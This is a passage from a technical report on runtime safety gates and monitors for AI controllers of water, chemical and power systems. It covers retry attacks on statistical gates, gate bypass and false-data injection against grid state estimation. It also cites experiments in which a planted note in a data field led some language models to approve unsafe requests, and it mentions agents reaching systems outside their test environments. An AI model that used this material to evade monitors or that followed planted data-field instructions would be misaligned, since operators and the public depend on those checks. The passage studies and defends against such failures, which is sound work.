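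Manual fallback can work on a large scale. In December 2015, attackers opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours by switching equipment by hand, and the companies were still operating with limited control systems two months later. They could do this because their equipment could be operated manually and their staff knew the substations. A utility that has removed its manual switches or no longer employs enough field staff does not have this fallback, even if its emergency plan includes it.

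Drills can show whether operators can still run the plant without the AI. A convincing drill would remove the AI controller, along with its forecasts and displays, without warning the shift and at a time when the plant has a wide safety margin. Observers would record how long operators take to make the first correct action and to stabilize the plant, and compare both times with the time available before harm occurs. Night shifts and staff who joined after the AI arrived should take part, because they are likely to have had the least practice. At least some drills should last a full shift or longer, since many people can manage for twenty minutes on adrenaline and a checklist. Emergencies that are too dangerous to stage at the real plant should be practiced in a simulator.

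The automatic fallback also needs testing. Engineers can cut the power to the AI's server, delay its messages or send an unsafe command, then measure whether the transfer finishes in time and how much the output jumps. They should also run the plant on the fallback for several days each season, because a rule that worked in spring may fail under summer demand.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a transfer is reliable. By the formula used earlier for test records, 30 drills without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one transfer in ten would fail. At two drills a year, that would take 15 years, and the staff and equipment would have changed well before then. Engineers can test automatic transfers hundreds of times because they are easy to repeat. Manual transfers are harder to repeat, and an operator who has practised them only a few times should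 not rely on them for anything that has to work the first time.

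## What a runtime guarantee covers and what it assumes

The case for a verification gate depends on the claim that an operator can retrain or replace the AI controller without repeating the safety argument. In a September 2026 preprint, Wan and colleagues work out the conditions under which this is true. The preprint contains proofs but no experiments, so it does not show whether a real plant meets those conditions.

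The claim has some experimental support. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) applied one gate to the decisions of several language models acting on an electricity distribution grid. The gate admitted none of 261 unsafe requests when data was falsified, and one of 69 when phases were wrongly labelled. But a test on a fixed set of requests does not show what happens when an AI keeps revising a proposal until the gate accepts it.

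### Why retries weaken a gate

Suppose a gate tests each proposal with a batch of random simulations, and wrongly admits 5 per cent of unsafe proposals. A language model or a search program will usually try again after a rejection. If it makes ten proposals, all unsafe, and the gate's errors are independent, the probability that the gate admits at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40.

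If a gate wrongly accepts each unsafe proposal with a probability of 5 per cent, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty unsafe proposals passes is 92 per cent. This can happen without the AI trying to defeat the gate, as long as it can retry with varied proposals. Capping the number of attempts reduces the risk but does not remove it. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) allows a language model at most four proposals per decision in a simulated chemical plant. At the same assumed error rate, there would still be a 19 per cent chance that at least one of four unsafe proposals passes.

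These figures change if the errors are related. When one bad sensor reading misleads the gate about every proposal in the same way, the risk stays at 5 per cent however many times the system retries. In the worst case the errors never coincide, so the risk is 5 per cent multiplied by the number of attempts and reaches 100 per cent at twenty attempts. Engineers who don't know how the errors are related have to plan for the worst case.

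Checking each proposal several times reduces the problem. If the gate runs three independent checks and follows the majority, its error rate falls from 5 to about 0.7 per cent, and the risk over ten unsafe proposals falls from 40 to 7 per cent. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that repeating checks in this way strengthens a verifier, while drawing new proposals does not. These figures hold only if the checks' errors are independent, and three simulations based on the same wrong pump curve will usually make the same mistake.

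A proposal that passes after many rejections also deserves more suspicion than one that passes immediately. Suppose the gate admits every safe proposal and 5 per cent of unsafe ones. If half of the AI's proposals are safe, about 5 per cent of those admitted will be unsafe. If only one in a hundred is safe, as may happen when the plant is in trouble and few actions would help, 83 per cent of those admitted will be unsafe. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics, where wrong answers made up a larger share of passes on problems that took a language model more attempts. For programming tasks, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work in which false passes limited the benefit of retrying and the best number of attempts was often small.

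### Certifying the whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues address this by having the gate determine the whole set of admissible actions without relying on the AI's proposals. For a tank with a variable-speed pump, the set might be every speed from 40 to 100 per cent. The AI can then try a thousand speeds, but the plant will execute only one in the set. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the set contains an unsafe speed, the risk of executing an unsafe speed for that decision is at most 1 per cent, because retrying does not change the set.

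An action is unsafe here if it would break a limit or leave the plant in a state from which the fallback could not recover it. Wan and colleagues call a gate "setwise sound" when its set contains no such action. They prove that no weaker property can limit the risk of executing an unsafe proposal for every possible AI. Their proof uses an AI with access to the plant's true state and the gate's set. This AI picks an unsafe action whenever the set contains one, so the probability of executing an unsafe action equals the probability that the set contains one. The result applies only to which actions the gate admits. A plant can be safe without a setwise sound gate, because some actions that nobody can certify would do no harm if executed.

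A gate can meet this condition without listing actions. A Simplex gate or a control barrier function applies a fixed rule to the plant's state, and that rule already determines which actions would pass. The warning applies to gates that evaluate proposals one at a time by random simulation, a statistical test or a learned model's score, including gates that use a language model as a judge.

### The bound on violations

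A plant has to stay safe over a whole period of operation, not just one decision. Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of breaking a safety limit at any time in the period is at most

Γ + Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> + *η*.

The gate works with a range of possible plant states, such as a water level between 2.5 and 2.7 metres, because the exact state is never known. The state-estimation risk, Γ, is the probability that the true state is ever outside that range. The admission-computation risk, *ε*<sub>*t*</sub>, is the probability that at decision *t* the gate certifies an action that would be unsafe for some state in that range. The last term, *η*, is the residual risk of the design-time certificate, the safety argument that engineers complete before operation. *η* covers the possibility that the fallback fails or that demand exceeds the assumed maximum.

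Suppose Γ and *η* are each 1 in 1,000 for a year, and the gate makes a decision every fifteen minutes with an *ε* of one in a million. Over about 35,000 decisions, the middle term, which comes from the gate's own calculation, grows to 0.035 and makes up nearly all of the total bound of 0.037.

A deterministic check removes the middle term. If the level is between 2.5 and 2.7 metres and leaving the pump off lowers it by at most 0.3 metres, the lowest possible result is 2.2 metres. This is above the 2-metre limit, so the gate admits the action. The check uses no random sampling, so the same range always produces the same answer, and engineers can prove in advance that the rule admits only actions that are safe everywhere in the range. Every *ε*<sub>*t*</sub> is therefore zero, and the bound in the example falls to 0.002. Any mistake in the rule is a design error and counts towards *η*. In classic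 Simplex the gate also receives the exact state, so only *η* remains.

Γ is easy to underestimate. If thirteen independent quantities each have a range that is right 95 per cent of the time, all thirteen ranges are right together only 51 per cent of the time. Γ must also cover the whole period, so a range with a 95 per cent chance of being right at any one moment is not enough.

Operators can change the AI freely only if the estimate of Γ also holds for every AI. Wan and colleagues point out that some statistical methods calibrate their ranges on the behaviour of one controller. A new controller may run the tank at levels that rarely appear in the old data, where the ranges are less accurate. An operator who uses such a method has to recheck part of the safety argument whenever the AI changes.

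### When the measurements cannot settle the question

Suppose the tank's level sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the AI proposes leaving the pump off for fifteen minutes. This is safe if the true level is 2.32 metres, because the water will fall to 2.02, but unsafe if the true level is 2.27, because the water will fall to 1.97. A single reading is a poor way to tell these two levels apart, because they differ by only 5 centimetres.

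Wan and colleagues measure how well the data distinguish two states by the total variation distance, *δ*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any event in the data. It is 0 if the states produce identical data and 1 if the data always reveal which state is the true one. For the two water levels it is about 0.2. Let *α* be the probability of a false admission in the unsafe state, and *β* the probability of a false rejection in the safe state. Then every possible gate satisfies

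*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

If the operator requires *α* to be no more than 0.01, *β* must be at least 1 − 0.01 − 0.2 = 0.79, so the gate will refuse the safe action at least 79 per cent of the time.

The gate can base its decision only on the data. If it admits the action at most 1 per cent of the time at 2.27 metres, it can admit it at most 20 percentage points more often at 2.32 metres, or 21 per cent of the time. It must therefore refuse at least 79 per cent of the time at 2.32 metres. This minimum holds for any kind of data with a *δ* of 0.2. If the sensor's errors follow a normal distribution, even the best possible gate would refuse about 97 per cent of the time.

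Better measurements can reduce the number of refusals. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026), a companion preprint, calculates that keeping both error rates at 5 per cent requires a separation of 3.29 standard deviations of the measurement error, or 33 centimetres between levels with one reading from the tank's sensor. Averaging 44 independent readings would reduce the required separation to 5 centimetres. But averaging does not remove a constant offset, and no number of readings helps if none of the sensors responds to the difference.

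The companion preprint also shows that sensors can be good at telling two particular states apart and still be useless for certifying an action, because the action must be safe in every state consistent with the data. Its example is an invented machine whose gap must stay wide enough for a hot restart. Sensors that measured only how the gap varied around the machine could distinguish two test conditions after about eight measurements, but they could never certify the restart because they did not detect the gap's average width. Moving 0.23 per cent of the measuring effort to a full scan made certification possible after 127 measurements. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why plant designers should choose sensors according to the limits the gate has to check.

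Engineers can also avoid the ambiguity by excluding the unsafe state at design time. For example, a float switch could start a second pump at 2.3 metres so that the level never reaches 2.27. Otherwise, the gate can allow only actions that are safe in both states. Running the pump is safe at either level, so the gate can allow it without determining the true level. If no proposed action is safe in every state consistent with the data, the fallback takes over. An operator could instead accept a small stated risk, but would then give up the hard guarantee.

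### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The guarantee depends on the no-bypass rule described earlier. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI finds a way around the gate and sends an unsafe command, even a perfect gate does not reduce that risk. Bypass is a realistic concern because AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had reached systems outside their test environments. An operator should therefore test the network for other routes to the actuators.

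A bypass can also be part of the gate's own rules. The AI may safely narrow the set of admissible actions, for instance by stating a preference among them, but it must not be able to widen it. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gate that skips its check when the AI reports high confidence, which an AI could always avoid by reporting high confidence every time. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested customer-service agents whose verifier could reject up to three proposals per turn. After that, the system accepted the last proposal by default so that the conversation could continue. This was reasonable in an experiment, where the researchers still counted any resulting violations. In a plant, the same rule would let an unsafe command through once the gate had rejected enough proposals.

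The guarantee, like any proof about a plant, also depends on the plant model, and a deterministic gate with a wrong model will make the same mistake every time. Wan and colleagues do not explain how to obtain an accurate model or a value for *η*, which is the harder part for most plants. They require *η* to hold for every AI. An AI that saves money by running the tank close to its lower limit will expose model errors that a more cautious AI would not, so a value of *η* based on the cautious AI's record is not enough. Published tests often avoid the problem. In *OperAItor*, for example, the simulation that checks proposals is an exact copy of the simulated plant. *TwinGridShield* (2026), which tests a gate for grid commands, acknowledges authorisation errors when its model differs from the grid.

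The fallback must work whenever the gate switches to it, but the proof guarantees this only if the gate has made no earlier mistake. If the gate admits even one unsafe action, the plant can reach a state from which nobody has shown that the fallback can recover, and it may then be too late for the gate to prevent harm by rejecting further actions.

Finally, the theory assumes one gate. Suppose a tank is at 2.5 metres, its minimum is 2 metres, and it has one gate for its pump and another for a valve that sends water to a neighbouring district. Either turning off the pump or opening the valve while the pump runs would lower the level to 2.2 metres, so each gate allows its own action. Together, the two actions lower the level to 1.9 metres. Wan and colleagues say that the risk calculation would have to be redone for several gates on separate channels. Until then, a plant with shared limits needs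 either one gate that checks all the commands or a fixed division of the safety margin. If each gate may use only 0.25 metres of the half-metre margin, both will block these actions.

### NASA's machine-checked proof

The basic Simplex argument is short enough for a computer to check every step. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) checked it at NASA using PVS, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from its logical rules. They wrote the argument in a notation that combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. In *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS*, Slagel, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) had built that notation into PVS and formally verified its rules of reasoning.

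The framework models the AI controller, the fallback and a monitor that checks a switching condition at least once every *τ* seconds. It also uses a handover condition, which describes states from which the fallback can keep the plant safe. The NASA team proved that the whole system stays safe if its designers can show the following:

1. The plant starts in a safe state, and either the switching condition or the handover condition is true.
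2. From any safe state, the plant remains safe while the AI runs under the monitor. If the switching condition fails, the handover condition is true.
3. From any state that meets the handover condition, the fallback keeps the plant safe for as long as it runs.

Designers only have to prove these three facts for their own plant, because the PVS theorem prover has already checked the proof that the facts make the whole system safe.

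In the NASA team's example, a vehicle must stop before it gets too close to a wall. Suppose it has 100 metres available and can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared. At full acceleration it reaches the halfway point after 10 seconds, travelling at 10 metres per second, and then needs the other 50 metres to stop. If the monitor checks once a second, it must hand over to the brakes by 40.5 metres, because the vehicle could cover another 9.5 metres before the next check. The team reports discovering the limit on the time between checks while working on the proof, a requirement that an informal argument can easily leave out.

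The proof in this example relies on only one fact about the AI, that it cannot exceed the maximum acceleration. The guarantee would not hold without this limit, because a vehicle that could accelerate twice as hard might be past the point of recovery before the next check. In a later paper on drones, Slagel and colleagues likewise assume limits on the untrusted controller's speed. They calculate how wide a warning zone must be for the fallback to turn a drone around before it leaves its permitted airspace. At a top speed of 20 metres per second, with one check a second and a turning radius of 50 metres, their formula gives 20 + 2 × 50 = 120 metres. In a plant, the equipment sets the corresponding limits, such as the pump's capacity and the speed of a valve.

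The drone paper adds rules for returning control to the AI. One rule proves that the system stays safe when control can pass in both directions. Another proves only that at least one possible run returns to a state where the AI may resume, so an operator who needs the AI back within an hour would have to prove a stronger property.

The proofs concern a mathematical model of the system, and both NASA papers set aside the difficulties of industrial deployment. The modeled monitor reads the true position and speed, whereas a real monitor has to rely on sensors. Engineers also need separate evidence that the plant's software does what the model describes. The NASA work greatly reduces the chance of a logical mistake in the Simplex argument, but such a mistake was probably never the largest risk for a real plant.

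### Service quality and unspecified harms

The bound on violations does not measure how well the plant runs, and a gate that refuses every proposal satisfies it perfectly.

*OperAItor* illustrates how much the AI and its gate can affect service. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a chemical plant in 20 fault scenarios, with 11 independent safety functions active throughout and an assumed charge of $20,000 for each plant stop. Without an AI, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. With three of the four language models they tested, and a validator checking the proposals, it stopped in 5 to 8. With the small model Llama 3.2 3B, it stopped in 13 when the proposals were checked only for format and permitted ranges, in 7 when deterministic rules also checked them, and in 15 when a second call to the same model acted as judge instead.

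The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences may be due to chance, and they paused the simulated plant while the AI was working, so the results do not show real-time performance. They do show that systems with the same safety functions can provide very different levels of service. An agent whose bad action is blocked also does not necessarily take a good one instead. In the customer-service tests by Sah and colleagues, agents completed the task after a blocked action at most 21 per cent of the time, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. Because losing water or power is itself dangerous, engineers should include a minimum level of service in the limits that the gate and the fallback enforce.

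The guarantee also does not cover harms that nobody wrote down as limits, and no proof about the gate can show that the list of limits is complete. Vyas and Mercangöz state that rule-based gates establish compliance with a policy, "not correctness of the policy itself". For example, an AI controller could keep the tank between 2 and 5 metres all year while saving electricity by refilling it as slowly as possible. The water would stand for longer, its chlorine would decay, and bacteria could grow. Every command would still pass the gate, and the probability of breaking the stated limits would stay within the proven bound. Engineers could add a limit on the age of the water once someone had noticed the problem.

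## When the gate and the AI rely on the same data

An AI controller and its gate can make the same mistake if both rely on the same faulty data. Suppose the level sensor in a water tank sticks at 3 metres while the true level falls to 2.1. The AI proposes leaving the pump off for fifteen minutes. The gate uses the same sensor, calculates that the level will fall to 2.7 metres, and approves the proposal. The true level then drops to 1.8 metres, below the tank's 2-metre minimum. The gate's arithmetic was correct, but its agreement with the AI was not evidence that the sensor reading was right.

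When the gate and the AI rely on the same false measurements or wrong network records, the gate can approve an action that then breaks a limit on the real grid. Qianxue Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, a preprint from November 2026. It is a common-cause failure in which the shared part is data instead of a power supply. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns of a similar problem beyond grids, where an AI planner, its monitor and its recovery mechanism may share sensors or clocks and so fail together.

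### How a control room builds its picture of the grid

Grid operators measure only some voltages and flows. SCADA collects these readings, and a program called a state estimator combines them with a model of the network to calculate the rest. The operator's computer model of the grid, often called a twin, starts from that estimate and predicts what an action would do.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, give the simplified linear version. The readings *z* depend on the state *x* through

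*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *H* describes the network and *e* contains the meter errors. The estimator chooses the state that fits the readings best:

*x̂* = (*H*<sup>T</sup>*WH*)<sup>−1</sup>*H*<sup>T</sup>*Wz*.

The matrix *W* gives accurate meters more weight. The residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. Bad-data detection raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold.

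Suppose two equally accurate meters measure the flow on one line, and the true flow is 50 megawatts. If one meter fails and reads 60, the estimate becomes 55, both readings differ from it by 5, and the alarm sounds. If both meters read 60, the estimate is 60, the residual is zero, and no alarm sounds. Liu and colleagues found that the same thing can happen across a whole grid, where false readings can pass the residual test, however wrong they are, if together they are consistent with a possible state of the grid.

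Such an attack is difficult because the attacker needs the current layout of the grid, which changes often and which normally only the control centre has. The attacker also has to alter readings from meters that are often in guarded substations, and an experienced operator might notice something odd.

Solar plants have made the second obstacle smaller. Many send their readings through equipment vendors' cloud services, and Xia cites a 2025 disclosure of 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three large vendors. Local distribution grids also have few other meters, so their estimators fill the gaps with demand forecasts that are typically off by about 30 per cent.

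Poor forecasts help an attacker. Suppose the estimator has two sources for one quantity, telemetry with a typical error of 1 per cent and a forecast with a typical error of 30 per cent. The estimator weights each source by the inverse square of its typical error, so the telemetry counts 900 times as much. If someone falsifies the telemetry by 10 per cent, the estimate moves by 9.99 per cent. Neither source then looks suspicious, because the telemetry differs from the estimate by only 0.01 per cent and the forecast differs by about 10 per cent, a third of its usual error.

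Wrong records can also cause estimator errors. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) describes such a case at MISO, which coordinated grid reliability in the American Midwest. At about 12:15 on August 14, 2003, MISO's estimator produced a result with an unacceptable mismatch because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the record but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again because the model still included another line that had since tripped. MISO's tools returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade of failures began. The Task Force considered a utility's computer failures and overgrown trees more important causes, but without a working estimator MISO could not give early warning.

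MISO's staff could at least see that the estimator had failed. Other errors in the records cause no mismatch. For example, if the records overstate how much power a line can carry, the estimator will never detect the error, because it doesn't use line ratings.

### A gate with optimistic line ratings

*TwinGridShield* measures how such an error affects a gate. Its author, Md Fazley Rafy, simulated a 14-bus grid on which an agent could change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers or do nothing. Like the solver-based gates described earlier, its gate tests each proposed action on a model of the grid and allows it only if the modeled grid stays connected and within its limits.

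A random source, standing in for a manipulated language model, made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases let 210 of them through, while the gate admitted none. Rafy cautions that this confirms only that the software follows its own rule, because the model that checked the proposals also determined which ones counted as unsafe.

In a second, more informative experiment, the gate kept its model but the simulated grid differed from it. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that the gate admitted.

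| Size of the error | True line ratings lower than in the model | Random errors in the load measurements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 16.9% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 5.6% |

With a 20 per cent rating error, the gate might use a limit of 100 megawatts for a line whose true limit is 80, and so admit an action that puts 95 on it. Load errors did less harm because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out, whereas the ratings were all wrong in the same direction. The percentages for 20 per cent errors come from 841 trials for ratings and 954 for loads, but they are calculated only from the unsafe proposals in those trials, so they are less precise than if every trial counted.

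A safety margin would solve this problem only if the operator knew how large the error could be. An operator who knew that ratings were at most 20 per cent too high, for example, could limit every line to 80 per cent of its recorded rating, and would give up a fifth of the grid's capacity. But an attacker can choose an error too large for the margin to cover.

### An attack on solar telemetry

Xia tested gates against such an attacker on a simulated distribution feeder, the part of the grid that delivers power to local customers. The feeder was a standard 123-bus test model with 26 solar plants added. The operator's twin was a separate model built from records, so it could be wrong about the simulated grid without the gate detecting the error.

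Each case involved a request to export more power from two to five solar plants that the operator had restricted. Extra export raises the voltage, which must not exceed 105 per cent of nominal. Xia adjusted the requests so that safe ones would bring the highest voltage to between 104 and 104.95 per cent, and unsafe ones to between 105.05 and 106.5 per cent. All 1,654 requests were therefore close to the limit, which makes the test much harder than ordinary operation.

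The attacker controlled the telemetry of all the solar plants and knew the operator's model and measurements, but could not alter SCADA readings or customers' smart meters. The false data made the voltage look lower than it was while disturbing the bad-data tests as little as possible. In a typical case, it changed no reported solar-plant voltage by more than about half a per cent.

Xia's proposed gate adds two checks to the twin and its bad-data detection. The first reads smart meters at four points where the twin predicts the action will raise the voltage most. It adds the predicted rise to each reading and rejects the request if any total exceeds the limit. The second carries out a quarter or half of the request as a probe and compares the actual voltage rise with the prediction.

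The table compares this gate with several alternatives. False admissions are a percentage of unsafe requests, and false rejections a percentage of safe ones.

| Gate | False admissions, solar attack | False admissions, wrong phase label | False rejections, correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin alone | 100 | 43 | 2 |
| Twin with bad-data detection | 95 | 42 | 3 |
| The same, with a 0.5% voltage margin | 71 | 13 | 51 |
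| The same, with a 1% voltage margin | 22 | 0 | 100 |
| Asks the solar plants for their voltages again | 94 | 41 | 3 |
| Compares smart meters with the estimate | 58 | 40 | 4 |
| Adds the predicted rise to smart-meter readings | 3 | 28 | 21 |
| Uses only the probe | 94 | 21 | 3 |
| Uses smart-meter readings and the probe | 3 | 12 | 22 |

The twin with bad-data detection worked well on correct data, but under attack it admitted 95 per cent of 147 unsafe requests (95 per cent confidence interval 90 to 97). The gate with both new checks admitted 3.1 per cent (1.3 to 7.3). Margins were a poor defence because the larger one rejected every safe request and still admitted 22 per cent of the unsafe ones. Asking the solar plants again did not help because the attacker repeated the false answer.

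The new gate rejected 22 per cent of safe requests on correct data, which is a real drawback, but the rejection rate depends heavily on how close a request is to the limit. With the smart-meter check alone, the gate rejected 56 per cent of safe requests within 0.25 per cent of the limit and only 1 per cent of those between 0.75 and 1 per cent away. An operator could therefore reserve the extra checks for requests that the twin estimates to be near a limit.

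Adding smart meters made the gate admit fewer unsafe requests but reject more safe ones. Under attack, it admitted 19 per cent of unsafe requests with one meter and 0.2 per cent with sixteen. False rejections rose from 11 to 37 per cent, because each extra meter is another chance for a reading error to push the total over the limit. When Xia reduced each meter's constant error from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, false admissions by the smart-meter check fell from 4.0 to 1.4 per cent and false rejections fell from 36 to 9 per cent.

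### Why the meters should overrule the estimate

In Xia's test, feeding smart-meter readings into the state estimator let through more unsafe requests than using the readings directly in the gate, even though combining measurements is the estimator's purpose. Both approaches used the same four meters and settings intended to produce 10 per cent false rejections. Under attack, the estimator approach admitted 31.9 per cent of unsafe requests (interval 24.8 to 39.0), compared with 8.4 per cent (6.0 to 10.9) for the gate that used the readings directly. On new cases, every gate rejected more safe requests than intended, but the rates were similar, at 15 to 18 per cent.

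The estimator does worse because its estimate is a compromise between all the readings. The four genuine readings are far outnumbered by false ones that appear equally accurate, and they typically removed only 16 per cent of the error that the attack had introduced.

Suppose the true voltage is 104.5 per cent of nominal, the attack has lowered the estimate to 103, and the request would add 1 point. The gate that uses the meter directly calculates 105.5 and rejects the request. The estimator corrects 16 per cent of the 1.5-point error to get 103.24. Adding 1 gives 104.24, which is below the limit, so the request passes.

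A gate that compares the meters with the estimate and raises an alarm if they differ also gives limited protection. The attacker can falsify data at only a few important points and keep the difference there within the meters' normal error. This gate admitted 58 per cent of the unsafe requests.

The estimator can do nearly as well as the direct check if engineers reduce the weight it gives to the solar telemetry. With those readings at 1/256 of their usual weight, it admitted 10.4 per cent, and the remaining difference of 2.1 points could be due to chance (interval −1.0 to 5.3). But the engineers have to know in advance which source to distrust. The direct check is also easier to audit, because it consists of one addition and one comparison per meter. The estimator does better when most of the data is sound. When the attacker controlled only the telemetry of the plants making the request,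 the reweighted estimator admitted 8.1 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the direct check.

### Attacks designed for the new gate

The earlier attack targeted the ordinary twin. Xia then gave the attacker full knowledge of each gate and its settings, including which meters the gate would read, but not their readings. For each request, the attacker chose the most promising of 18 prepared attacks. The test used 300 new cases, 143 of them unsafe.

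At first the new gate admitted 87 per cent of the unsafe requests. It took the present voltage from independent meters but still relied on solar telemetry to predict how much the voltage would rise, so false telemetry could make the rise look small. The fix was to calculate the rise from the export limits the operator had set, which the attacker could not change.

After this correction, attacks designed for each gate got 20 per cent of unsafe requests past the new gate, 78 per cent past the estimator with smart-meter readings, and 36 per cent past the reweighted estimator. For the 39 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a per cent, the rates were 1.7 per cent for the new gate and 43 per cent for the estimator with smart-meter readings. Most of the unsafe requests that the new gate still let through would therefore have exceeded the limit by half a per cent or less.

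An operator should plan with the 20 per cent figure, since the 3.1 per cent applies only to an attacker who does not know about the gate. Even 20 per cent may be too low, because it comes from a search of 18 attacks and a more inventive attacker might find a better one. Xia had also predicted that at least 90 per cent of the attacks would change the predicted rise by no more than 0.2 per cent, but only 71 per cent did.

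### When the records are wrong

Power lines usually carry three phases, each on its own wire, and a small solar plant may connect to only one. If the records list the wrong phase for the plant, the twin predicts the rise in voltage on the wrong wire. Xia found this the most dangerous of the ordinary record errors. With this error and no attacker, the twin with bad-data detection admitted 42 per cent of 98 unsafe requests.

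Smart meters helped less here because the operator's list of which meter is on which phase comes from the same faulty records. Their readings reduced false admissions to 28 per cent. The probe alone reduced them to 21 per cent because it tests how the real grid responds, and both together reduced them to 12 per cent. The gate also rejected 30 per cent of the safe requests in these cases, which is reasonable when the model is wrong.

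Most of the remaining errors followed small probes, where the unexpected part of the voltage rise was hard to distinguish from meter noise. A larger probe would make it clearer but could itself push the voltage over the limit. Taking a second set of readings is safer but slower, because each on-demand reading can take minutes.

Bad-data detection caught the largest errors in the records. When the records gave the wrong position for a switch, no gate with bad-data detection admitted an unsafe request. But the twin with bad-data detection also rejected every safe request until someone corrected the record. As at MISO, a large error stopped the tools from working, which at least alerted the staff.

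These results come from snapshots of one feeder in steady state, and nobody has repeated them on real equipment, so the exact percentages are unlikely to apply elsewhere. The reason the twin fails is more general, because it follows from how estimators weight their data.

### Language models with access to independent meters

The tests above took each request as given. Xia also had three Anthropic language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide on the requests. Each model had tools to run the state estimator and the twin, read up to 12 smart meters, carry out one probe, and approve, reduce, reject or escalate a request. The first study had 1,500 runs on 150 cases, 50 each with correct data, false solar data and wrong phase labels.

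The models read smart meters in 89 to 100 per cent of the runs without a gate, although nothing required them to. Xia had expected them to trust the false estimate, as a simple script did. None of the models' decisions on 174 unsafe requests under the solar attack caused a violation, which puts the true violation rate below about 2.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

That caution weakened when Xia added a note to the data, supposedly from the company managing the solar plants, saying that verification was not required. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, but none where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. The numbers are small, but they show that text in a data field can weaken a check the AI is free to skip.

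Written instructions did not clearly help. With wrong phase labels, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus caused violations in 4, 1 and 0 of 23 unsafe requests. After Xia put the checking procedure in the prompt, they caused violations in 1, 4 and 2, and differences this small could easily be chance. The procedure was part of the problem because it was simpler than the gate's statistical tests. A script that followed it exactly still caused six violations.

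When Xia applied the gate to the models' decisions, it removed seven violations and added none (*p* = 0.016). On correct data, the models allowed only 68 to 76 per cent of the extra solar power that would have been safe, while a script that trusted the estimate and whose decisions the gate checked allowed 96 per cent. With a good gate in place, a cautious agent may add little safety and waste a good deal of power.

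In a second study, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate themselves as a checking tool. Using it was optional in half of the runs, and in the other half the grid carried out only what the tool had approved. Each model had 298 runs in each arrangement, 164 of them with unsafe requests.

| Decision-maker | Violations, checker voluntary | Violations, checker mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
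| Sonnet | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| Script that never calls the checker | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

Making the checker mandatory did not reduce the models' violations. They rose slightly, but the increases are consistent with chance (*p* = 0.73 and 0.25). When the checker was optional, Haiku used it in 93 per cent of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Apart from one tiny excess caused by the checker's own probe, the violations came from requests that the checker had wrongly approved, mostly because of phase labels, so requiring the models to use it could not prevent them.

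The rule is meant for controllers like the script in the last row, which never called the checker. The mandatory version therefore blocked all 72 of the script's violations, along with every safe request. An operator cannot know that the next model, or the same model after reading a misleading note, will check as carefully as Haiku and Sonnet did here. The requirement reduced safe solar power by only 5 percentage points for Haiku and 2 for Sonnet, a small loss in exchange for not having to depend on their habits. The trials covered one family of models, and the attackers did not adapt to how the models checked.

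### How many false measurements a monitor can tolerate

Xia's gate worked because the attacker could not alter the smart meters. Al-Eryani calculates how much trustworthy data a monitor needs in an October 2026 preprint on mobile networks. The AI controller shifts load between radio cells, and the monitor switches to a fallback when a cell approaches overload. Many of the monitor's measurements come from customers' phones, which an attacker can own.

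An attacker who creates real traffic with those phones is easier to defend against than one who falsifies some of the measurement channels. When the traffic is real, the monitor measures the true load and switches to the fallback in time, although in simulation the fallback failed once the extra load became large enough.

Suppose four gauges measure the level in a tank. Two read 3 metres and two read 2.1. If up to two gauges may be false, either pair could be correct, and no computation on the readings can determine which. With a fifth gauge, at least three would always agree on the true level. In general, tolerating *q* false gauges requires at least 2*q* + 1 gauges.

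Al-Eryani proves a general version for networks in which different channels measure different things. When the measurements have no random noise and the monitor lets the AI stay in control throughout the trigger set, the monitor can guarantee safety against *q* false channels if and only if any 2*q* channels can be removed and the rest still determine the network's state. The "only if" half also assumes that the AI controller can drive the network into the state that the false data conceals.

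The condition can be easier to meet when the safety limit depends on only part of the state, because the monitor needs to know only that part. In a simulated ring of six cells with eight channels, the monitor could tolerate one false channel if it had to know the load on every cell, but three if the limit concerned only the total load. It could tolerate two if the limit applied to one cell or to two cells on opposite sides of the ring, but still only one if limits applied to three cells. An operator therefore has to check each case.

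The larger gain comes from measurements that the attacker cannot reach. Six of the eight channels came from phones and two from counters inside the base stations. With a third counter, the trusted counters alone could determine the whole state, so the monitor would not be misled even if all six phone channels were false. On this ring, two counters in neighbouring cells worked better than two on opposite sides, but a different network could reverse that result.

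When the condition fails, the monitor can maintain safety or keep the AI in service, but not both. Al-Eryani ran one attack against five monitors in a simulation without noise, where a load deviation above 1 counts as unsafe.

| Monitor | Switch to fallback | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
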